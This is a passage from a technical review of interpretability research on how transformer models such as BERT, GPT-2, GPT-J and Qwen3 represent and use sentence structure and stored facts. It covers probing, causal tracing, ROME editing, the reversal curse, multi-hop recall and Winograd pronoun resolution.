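| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

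Probes easily detect both parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT, but only removing the part-of-speech information hurts its predictions. Across the six properties tested, a small sample, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much removing a property hurt predictions.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses dependency types. The evidence is weaker here, because deleting 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors ruins the predictions whichever directions are deleted. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its pretraining, its accuracy was 4.7% whether the deleted directions encoded dependency types or were chosen at random.

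The same test indicates that BERT uses part of speech to predict hidden words. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech classes lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" after the removal.

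The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. Removing information about these boundaries from layers 5 to 7 made BERT somewhat worse at predicting hidden words, so it may use phrases in earlier layers but not in the last. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property after it was removed.

### Probe scores and grammar scores in 32 models

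If models use the structure that probes find, a model with a higher probe score might also do better on grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked this on BLiMP with their 32 models and three syntactic probes: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the vectors, and a probe that picks each word's head. For each model they took the layer where the probe did best on newspaper text. They applied the probe to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted a straight line across the models:

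$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \text{error}$$

For the structural probe, β₁ was 0.133, so models that scored ten points higher on the probe scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average. The adjusted R² was 0.049, so probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, after correcting for chance fit. The p-value was 0.117, meaning that a slope at least this far from zero would appear about 12% of the time if the two scores were unrelated.

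| Probe | All of BLiMP | Reflexives | Subject–verb agreement | Questions with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 (p = 0.117) | 0.268 (p = 0.019) | 0.007 (p = 1.0) | −0.033 (p = 1.0) |
| Rotated and rescaled | 0.035 (p = 0.157) | 0.364 (p = 0.002) | 0.014 (p = 1.0) | −0.027 (p = 1.0) |
| Head word | −0.033 (p = 0.998) | 0.005 (p = 1.0) | 0.041 (p = 1.0) | −0.028 (p = 1.0) |

The entries are adjusted R² values, and the p-values for single areas are corrected for testing 13 areas. Only reflexives gave a significant result, and Agarwal and colleagues distrust it. They also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in older word vectors that ignore context. This probe should have nothing to do with grammar, yet it predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms about as well (adjusted R² 0.299, p = 0.009).

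The correlation across models could be weak even if every model uses the structure it encodes. Suppose all 32 reliably identify a verb's subject and use it to choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates", but differ in how well they represent adverbs. Their probe scores would then differ even though their agreement scores were the same. A strong correlation wouldn't prove that models use the structure either, since a better-trained model may score higher on both measures without one causing the other.

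Two of their other analyses compare sentences within a single model, so they bear more directly on the question. The first covers only the link between a verb and its subject. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", so the researchers checked whether the probe linked those two words and whether the model preferred the right verb form. In three of four difficult sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only about 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. If each were right 60% of the time, independently, they would match on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pairs.

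The second analysis compared the probe's score on sentences from pairs the model got right with its score on sentences from pairs the model got wrong. The score was significantly higher for the first group in at least five models on only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets.

Probe scores therefore predict grammatical performance poorly, even for the same model and sentence. The study does not establish whether the models ignore the structure, because it did not test how changing their vectors affects their output. Each probe reads a single layer, and a model could take the subject from another layer or in a form that the probe does not detect.

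### "Promised" and "told"

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, whereas in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. A rule that picks the noun nearest to "leave" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) used such sentences to compare what a probe can extract from a model with what the model answers. They wrote 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, split evenly between verbs like "told" and verbs like "promised".

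In one task, a model must choose whether "John is understood to leave early" or "Mary is understood to leave early" better describes the situation. Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 95.8% of the "told" items but only 58.3% of the "promised" items. A linear probe on the model's vectors identified the right person in 100% of the "promised" items. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes who will leave but defaults to the nearest noun when it answers.

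The 58.3% is 14 correct answers out of 24, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 76%. The score also depends heavily on the question format. When the researchers asked directly who is understood to leave, the same model got 79.2% of the "promised" items right. In two other versions that averaged over both orders of the options or labels, it got 93.8% and 95.8%. Most of the gap at 14 billion parameters therefore seems to come from the question format. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B stayed at 50% and 65% on those two versions, so option order alone does not explain its difficulty.

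The probe's 100% accuracy is the best result from 200 probes, covering 40 layers and five combinations of word vectors. If 200 independent probes gave random answers on 24 items, the best would typically get 18 or 19 right (75–79%). Neighbouring layers are similar, so picking the best probe inflates the score less than this, and chance is very unlikely to produce a perfect score.

A probe could also succeed by learning which verbs go with which answer. Lu and colleagues tested this by retraining the probe with each verb left out in turn. For Qwen3-14B, the probe that had scored 100% still reached 88.9% on verbs it had not seen, and another reached 97.2%. In the six smaller models, accuracy on unseen verbs was between 8% and 50%. The high probe scores for those models mostly reflect the verb's identity, so there is little support for the claim that the models encode who will leave.

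Interventions had mixed results. Pushing Qwen3-0.6B's vectors along the probe's direction corrected none of its wrong answers, at any strength. Replacing its vectors with those from another sentence helped, especially if the model had answered that sentence correctly. The effect was largest ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. The usable information may therefore be in a different place and form from what the probe reads.

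Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a similar mismatch on tasks unrelated to grammar. In six Pythia models, a probe could read the tested variable almost perfectly from early in training, but pushing the vectors along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage.

### Entailment models that ignored word order

Fine-tuning also affects whether a model uses what it encodes. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The usual training set, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs written by crowd workers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. In the training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it.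 About half of those 261 contain a negation that by itself indicates that the answer is no.

The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them. It fails, for example, on the pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", because the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it.

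BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it almost always answered that the first sentence entails the second, which made it nearly perfect on the half where that was correct and left it far below chance on the other half. It scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves, so they weren't following the same rule as BERT.

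BERT had done well on subject–verb agreement in other tests, which suggests that it can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute much of BERT's failure to MNLI, whose examples rarely show that word order matters for the answer.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested whether BERT lacks the relevant sentence structure or encodes it without using it. If BERT lacks the structure, it would have to learn each construction separately from many examples. If it encodes the structure but has not learned to use it, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others as well. They took sentences from MNLI, paired each with a version that swapped its subject and object, and added the pairs to the training data with the label "not implied". One added pair was "This small collection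 contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".

| HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All word-overlap pairs | 28 | 73 |
| With a relative clause | 33 | 83 |
| With a prepositional phrase | 41 | 89 |

Adding about 400 pairs, 0.1% of the training set, was enough to raise accuracy on simple swaps to 100%. Reaching 73% accuracy overall took 1,215 pairs. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, and adding randomly shuffled sentences didn't help.

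BERT's accuracy fell on pairs where the overlap rule is right, but it ended up about the same as on pairs where the rule is wrong. This suggests that BERT did not just learn to predict "no" more often when the words match, since that would have lowered accuracy on the first kind of pair about as much as it raised accuracy on the second.

Accuracy improved on relative clauses and prepositional phrases even though the added pairs did not target them. This is good evidence that BERT already represented subjects and objects but had not been using those representations for this task. Passive sentences were the exception, with accuracy reaching only 13%, and adding passive examples worked even less well. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a strong representation of passives.

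The 2019 scores on commonsense benchmarks mostly come from fine-tuned models. If a model can answer a benchmark's training questions without using sentence structure, it may learn to do so during fine-tuning, even though it encodes that structure.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked how much word order a model needs to see in pretraining. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia, after shuffling the words in each sentence so that none stayed in its original place. The model could still learn which words occur together in a sentence, but it saw almost no normal English syntax. They then fine-tuned it on unshuffled examples of each task.

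| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled sentences | Normal text, no position information | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 66.9 |
| PAWS (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English?) | 52.5 | 31.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

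The figures are percentages correct, except CoLA's, which are correlations with human judgements multiplied by 100 and varied a lot between runs. Shuffling lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks scored by accuracy. The PAWS result was surprising because its designers built it from sentences that share most of their words but differ in word order.

The fourth column shows that word order still matters. The model in that column had no information about word positions in pretraining or fine-tuning, and it did little better than chance on PAWS. The model pretrained on shuffled text could use positions, and it probably learned from the PAWS training examples how word order changes meaning. A high score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model uses syntax it learned in pretraining.

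The shuffled models also did well on some probes trained to find syntax, sometimes almost matching the normal model. They did worse on tests that compare a model's own predictions without a trained probe. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may be flawed.

None of these tasks is a commonsense benchmark, but the same doubt applies to Winograd schemas. The twin sentences about the trophy differ in using "big" or "small", so a model could in principle answer both without using word order. "The suitcase doesn't fit in the trophy because it's too big" would be a stricter test of structure, because it has the same words as the "big" sentence but "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

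### Editing the structure inside a model

If a model does use structure, editing that structure should change its answers in a predictable way. The study of spatial and family relations by Diego-Simón and colleagues, described in the previous section, found such changes. An August 2026 study went further and moved single words to new grammatical positions inside a model. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. (McCoy and Linzen, who built HANS, are among the authors.)

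They describe a sentence as a set of words, each paired with a role such as "subject" or "adjective of the object". Each word has a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*. The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* combines them into a grid of numbers by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. If "polite" has the vector (1, 2), and the roles "adjective of the object" and "adjective of the subject" have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), the two products are

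$$\text{polite}\otimes\text{object}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{polite}\otimes\text{subject}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

(The numbers are invented.) The same word gives a different grid in each role, so adding up the grids for a whole sentence keeps track of who did what. A trained linear map then turns the sum into a vector of the model's own size:

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

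The researchers fitted these vectors and the map to GPT-OSS's own vectors on six tasks: arithmetic, logic, predicting what a piece of code returns, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. They then replaced the model's vectors for the input at every layer with the approximations. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points.

To edit a sentence, the researchers subtracted the part for one pairing and added the part for another. For example, if the model reads "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting the part that pairs "polite" with the object and adding the part that pairs it with the subject should make the model respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective this way produced the intended output in 98.0% of cases. Moving a relative clause worked in 95.8%, even though one of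 the verbs then had to change from singular to plural. The average over 31 kinds of edit, across all six tasks, was 90.3%.

Such an edit might work by changing only a word's place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues compared edits that followed the grammar of the sentence with edits that followed word order alone, and only the grammatical edits worked reliably. The success rate dropped substantially when they edited only the vectors of the moved word and not those of the words after it. Information about a word's role therefore seems to be spread over several positions, which may be one reason a probe or an edit at a single position can miss it.

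Grammatical structure didn't appear everywhere. The vector at the full stop holds much of the information about the sentence before it. In seven models, including GPT-OSS, roles based on a word's linear position in the sentence fit this vector clearly better than roles based on syntax.

These edits are stronger evidence than any probe score that a current model uses sentence structure to produce its answers. However, the sentences came from templates, and the researchers chose the possible roles in advance. The rewriting tasks also require structure, since turning an active sentence into a passive one depends on identifying its subject and object. A commonsense question with two options may not require it, so a model that can use structure could still choose its answer by association.

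## How transformers store and retrieve facts

To decide what "it" refers to in the trophy sentence, a model needs both the sentence's structure and facts that the sentence leaves out, such as that an object can't fit inside a container smaller than itself. Models learn such facts in pretraining and store them in their parameters. Researchers have mostly studied facts about named things, such as who owns a company, because these usually have one right answer that is easy to check.

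### Fill-in-the-blank tests

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". Its test, LAMA, uses pretrained models without fine-tuning. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank and scores a point only if the expected word comes first. Most of the facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and others from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge such as "Ravens can fly".

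| Type of fact | Facts | Always giving the most common answer (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, each answer fits one subject (capitals) | 937 | 1.8 | 74.5 |
| Wikidata, many subjects share an answer (makers of products) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Wikidata, subjects also have several answers (diplomatic relations) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| Places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
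| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | 19.2 |

BERT does very well on capitals, but on relations that can have several correct answers, it beats the rule of always giving the most common answer by only two percentage points. These scores count only BERT's top-ranked word, which is a strict test. Across all the Wikidata facts, the expected word was among BERT's top ten predictions about 60% of the time.

The ConceptNet score is especially hard to interpret because many words can correctly fill the same blank, a problem *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises in LAMA. BERT-large completed "Birds have ___" with "wings", which counted as wrong because the expected word was "feathers", and "A pond is for ___" with "swimming" instead of "fish". Some answers were real mistakes, such as saying that a joke would make you want to "cry", but the 19.2% score probably understates how much everyday knowledge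 BERT has.

### Right answers without the fact

A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model knows the fact. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned only which subjects and answers tend to occur together in text. Some names also reveal the answer, as in "London Jazz Festival is located in ___". *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) lists guessable names among several criticisms of the LAMA benchmark.

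The wording of the prompt can also determine the answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid both the subject and the answer, giving BERT-large only prompts such as "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution when the prompts included the subjects.

They then built a second dataset with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation is equally common. BERT's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The five words it predicted most often for each relation still made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the items.

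Prompts may score better on LAMA only because they fit its answers better. On questions about the city where someone worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, even though it states a different fact.

Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly guesses from the prompt, but their figures suggest that it also uses some information about the subject. Always giving the most common answer would score about 22% on LAMA and less than 2% on the new dataset, where answers are evenly distributed. BERT scores about 8 points higher than that on LAMA and almost 15 points higher on the new dataset. Part of that lead might come from answers that can be guessed from the subject's name.

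Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models change their answers when a statement is negated. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". A statement and its negation should never have the same answer, but the top word was the same in 31% of ConceptNet pairs and 54% of pairs for Wikidata relations with several answers.

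A single misleading word also changed many answers. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT's top word was "talk". Kassner and Schütze took 146 ConceptNet items that BERT had answered correctly and put one of its highly ranked wrong answers in front of each. BERT then answered only 17% correctly. A random word had less effect, but BERT still answered only 48% correctly.

These are shortcuts in the sense used here, because the association between "birds" and "fly" gives the right answer to one sentence and the wrong answer to its negation. However, BERT learned negation when Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned it to label simple artificial statements as true or false, and it labeled all the unseen statements correctly. Chat models, which developers fine-tune on much more varied questions, no longer make the mistake about birds.

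### The steps of recalling a fact

When a model does retrieve a fact, several parts of the network contribute. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J complete sentences like "Beats Music is owned by" with words like "Apple". Each layer ℓ adds two contributions to the vector *x* of token *i*:

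$$x_i^{\ell}=x_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell}+m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* comes from the attention heads and *m* from the feed-forward layer. The researchers can set either to zero and measure what changes.

First, the early feed-forward layers add information about the company to the vector at "Music", the last token of its name. To see what a vector contains, Geva and colleagues converted it into word probabilities, as the model does after its last layer. GPT-2's top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In later layers, almost half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Removing the early feed-forward contributions cut this share by about 88%, while removing the attention contributions cut it by less than 30%.

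GPT-2 computes the vector at "Music" before it reaches "is owned by", so this step can't depend on which fact will complete the sentence. That may be why the vector encodes so many different facts.

Next, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last token, "by". Attention heads there then extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music". To test these steps, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to other words over a range of layers. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drop in later layers, which fits the proposed order.

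For 68% of GPT-2's correct answers, the answer was already the top-ranked word in the attention output of at least one layer. It ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads select one attribute from many rather than copying the most prominent one.

These steps describe only how the two models process queries that they answer correctly, and other transformers may rely on different components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that GPT models rely on early feed-forward layers to recall facts, while Qwen models rely more on attention.

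### Causal tracing and editing

If particular layers store a fact, damaging and repairing the vectors there should affect the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find these places. It runs the model three times:

1. The model reads the normal sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
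2. The researchers add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. They add the same noise but restore one vector *h*, at one token and layer, to its value from the first run.

The indirect effect of *h* is how much of the probability comes back:

$$\text{IE}(h)=P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored})-P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

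Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store facts about the subject.

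They then tried to change such facts by editing one feed-forward layer, with a method called ROME. It treats a matrix *W* in the layer as a lookup table. A vector *k*, the key, stands for the subject, and *Wk* gives information about it. To replace that information with *v*\*, ROME changes *W* as little as possible. If the keys have length 1 and don't overlap, the new matrix is

$$\hat W=W+(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

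Suppose the keys for the Space Needle and the Louvre are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the values for Seattle and Paris are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Moving the Space Needle to Paris gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the edit changes the first column from Seattle to Paris and leaves the Louvre's column unchanged. Keys in a real model overlap, so an edit can also alter other facts. ROME limits this by using statistics about keys in Wikipedia text.

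After these edits, GPT-2 XL nearly always gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edits should not affect, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the false facts just as reliably, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

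*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relation between where tracing locates a fact and where editing it works best. If tracing finds where facts are stored, as the results above seem to confirm, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

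Part of the reason may be that ROME works in almost every layer. Hase and colleagues found that its average score was above 96% in every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, they also found a weak link between tracing and editing success with other editing methods, measures of success and models. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. The edit may instead add a signal strong enough to override the fact, wherever it came from.

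### Facts learned in one direction

ROME's edits work in one direction only. Meng and colleagues note that changing a model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the same limitation in ordinary training.

"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. Some facts always had the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, GPT-3 named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts that always had the name first, it produced the right description 50.0% of the time when given the name, but never named the right person when given the description. It assigned the right name no higher probability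 than a random name from the training set.

The way the model recalls facts may explain this. If it looks up facts from the subject's vector, training on sentences that begin with one name may change what it retrieves for that name but not for the other.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. Berglund and colleagues collected 1,573 pairs in which GPT-4 had correctly named a celebrity's parent. When given the parent's name, it named the celebrity in only 33% of them, even with ten attempts at each. This evidence is less direct than that from invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in the training data.

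The models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so they have the necessary logic. The failure also depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model pretrained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

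Golovneva and colleagues point out that more data alone doesn't solve the problem, because many facts remain rare even in very large text collections. The problem should affect everyday facts less, since people write about birds and wings in either order but seldom begin a sentence with Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

### Where everyday knowledge is stored

It is less clear that models store everyday knowledge in the same way. "The Space Needle is in" has one right answer, largely determined by the subject, whereas whether a tree can kick a ball depends on the subject, verb and object together. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, applied causal tracing to statements of the second kind, which a model had to label true or false.

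Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL correctly judged only 51% of the statements in one dataset, about chance, and tracing found no pattern. After fine-tuning on similar statements, it correctly judged 77%, and tracing found clear effects at the subject, verb and object, mainly in early feed-forward layers. This resembles the result for named things, but the information comes from all three parts of the statement and from earlier layers. Some of the pattern may come from the fine-tuning itself, which taught GPT-2 to make these judgements.

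Gupta and colleagues then edited the model to correct its mistakes. Editing at the verb corrected 88% of the wrong judgements in that dataset. The correction often carried over when a synonym replaced the subject or the object, but it hardly reached full paraphrases or the reasons behind a judgement:

| Statements after editing at the verb | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited statement | 0 | 88 |
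| Synonym for the subject ("Dirt absorbs oil") | 21 | 57 |
| Synonym for the verb ("Soil consumes oil") | 23 | 34 |
| Synonym for the object ("Soil absorbs grease") | 23 | 71 |
| Paraphrases ("Ground takes in oil" for "Soil absorbs oil") | 34 | 37 |
| Reasons ("Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil") | 31 | 31 |

The gains on synonyms may partly reflect how broad the edits were. The edits also changed about 42% of the judgements they should have left unchanged, on different statements such as "Soil absorbs fire".

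ROME's edits to named facts carried over to 96% of rewordings. The comparison is rough, because those rewordings kept the subject's name, whereas "Ground takes in oil" shares only its last word with the original statement. Still, the commonsense edits seem to have changed judgements about closely matching statements without changing the knowledge that supports them. Everyday knowledge may therefore be spread over many related associations, with no single entry to edit. The commonsense study covers only two sizes of GPT-2, so larger models may differ.

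*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) offers another way to separate the two kinds of knowledge, by pretraining models on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. Such a model can't learn where the Space Needle is, but it can still learn that large objects don't fit into small containers. If it matched an ordinary model on a commonsense benchmark, that would suggest the benchmark depends little on facts about named things.

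### Combining two facts

Many questions require a model to retrieve one fact and use it to find another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it needs to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the model first represented Texas internally and then combined it with the idea of naming a capital to predict "Austin".

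The researchers also tested their interpretations by replacing some of Claude's internal representations. When they replaced "antonym" with "synonym", Claude completed "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large". These experiments show that a production model can use intermediate results it doesn't write down. The experiments cover selected prompts, so they don't measure how often the model succeeds at this.

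*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on multi-step questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. *ImplicitHop* used only questions for which the model could correctly answer each step separately, and excluded chains whose first and last items were directly linked in Wikidata.

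| Facts to combine | Facts only in memory (%) | Facts in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64 | 100 |
| 3 | not given here | at least 94 |
| 4 or more | at most 12 | falls steeply; 29 or less at 6 |

In the prompt condition, the researchers replaced every name with an invented one and mixed in 16 unrelated chains of facts, so the models couldn't rely on memory or pick the only plausible answer. The models therefore struggle less with combining facts in general than with combining facts they have to retrieve from their own parameters.

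The order of the recall steps suggests why. Early layers add information to a name's vector when the name is in the text, but the question about *Jaws* doesn't include the director's name. If the model identifies him only in the middle or upper layers, the early layers that would add his year of birth have already run. When the prompt states both facts, attention heads can read them directly.

Zhang and Chen (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They trained transformers on artificial facts and then asked two-step questions whose intermediate answer had not appeared in any two-step training question. A standard transformer got almost none right. They also built models that run through their layers twice and feed the intermediate answer into the second round as if it were a word in the text. Two of the three versions answered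 almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When training covered every word, as it does for ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in real models, information from a later step can appear at the last token before information from an earlier one. The words of the question seem to bring up a likely answer by association, and this early signal influences the final prediction more in weaker models and on longer chains. A correct answer to a two-step question therefore doesn't prove that the model used the intermediate fact.

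A model that writes out its reasoning can put the director's name into the text and then process it from the first layer. Log-likelihood scoring doesn't allow this, because it compares the probabilities of the given options before the model writes anything. A low score on a question that needs two facts may therefore reflect the scoring method as well as missing knowledge.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

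A model's writing may not reveal the facts it holds. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on 92 real and invented historical events. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones. Yet the model expressed uncertainty more often on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't, because such phrases are often a matter of style in classical texts. The perplexity gap may overstate the model's historical knowledge, since invented events can also contain unusual combinations of words.

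In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) looked for answers that models store but don't give. The method presents a question with several possible answers and uses the model's internal states to identify the one it represents as correct. Across eight models from five families, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. For questions whose answers the models hadn't stored, accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40. Accuracy stayed high when a model concealed a stored answer, but fell to this lower range after researchers removed the knowledge from the model.

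Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, so these figures don't mean that the models could have recalled every answer unaided. Commonsense benchmarks also provide a list of options. A model can choose wrongly on such a test because it lacks the fact, or because it holds the fact but doesn't use it.

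## How a model combines structure and knowledge to resolve a pronoun

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul. If "available" replaces "successful", "he" refers to George. Working this out takes both the sentence's structure (Paul did the calling) and everyday knowledge (someone who tries may fail, and someone who gets a call may be busy). *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) traces how transformers combine the two. In psychology, a situation model is a representation of the things a text describes and the relations between them, including unstated ones.

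### Four versions of each pair

Yamakoshi and colleagues took 38 sentence pairs from the Winograd Schema Challenge and 162 from WinoGrande. They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities that masked models such as BERT gave to the two candidates in its place. Each pair came in four versions:

| Condition | Twin sentences |
|---|---|
| Context cue | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful / available. |
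| Grammatical cue | They tried to call George but ___ weren't [hidden] / wasn't [hidden]. |
| Both cues | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful / wasn't available. |
| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible / available. |

When the only cue is grammatical, a model only needs to match a singular or plural verb to the right noun. In the synonym condition, replacing the word with a synonym doesn't change the answer.

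### Swapping vectors between twins

An interchange intervention copies part of a model's computation from one sentence into another. The researchers run the model on both twins and save the internal vectors. They then rerun the "successful" sentence, replacing one vector, at one layer and position, with the corresponding vector from the "available" sentence. If the model's preference moves from Paul towards George, the vector at that layer and position carried information about which twin the model was processing.

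The odds ratio *E* measures the size of the shift:

$$E=\frac{P(\text{Paul})/P(\text{George})\ \text{before the swap}}{P(\text{Paul})/P(\text{George})\ \text{after the swap}}$$

Suppose the model gives Paul a probability of 0.06 and George 0.02, a ratio of 3, and that after the swap it gives Paul 0.01 and George 0.04, a ratio of 0.25. Then *E* = 3 / 0.25 = 12. A swap that leaves the ratio unchanged gives *E* = 1, and in this example any *E* above 3 reverses the answer. Because *E* depends only on the ratios, a shift between two very unlikely words counts as much as the same relative shift between two likely ones.

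### Scores when both twins must be right

Before looking inside the models, the researchers tested them without fine-tuning. Their strict score counts a pair as correct only if the model prefers the right candidate in both twins. A weaker score requires only that the context word move the model's preference in the right direction.

| | Context cue, strict (%) | Context cue, weak (%) | Grammatical cue, strict (%) |
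|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 15.5 | 65.0 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
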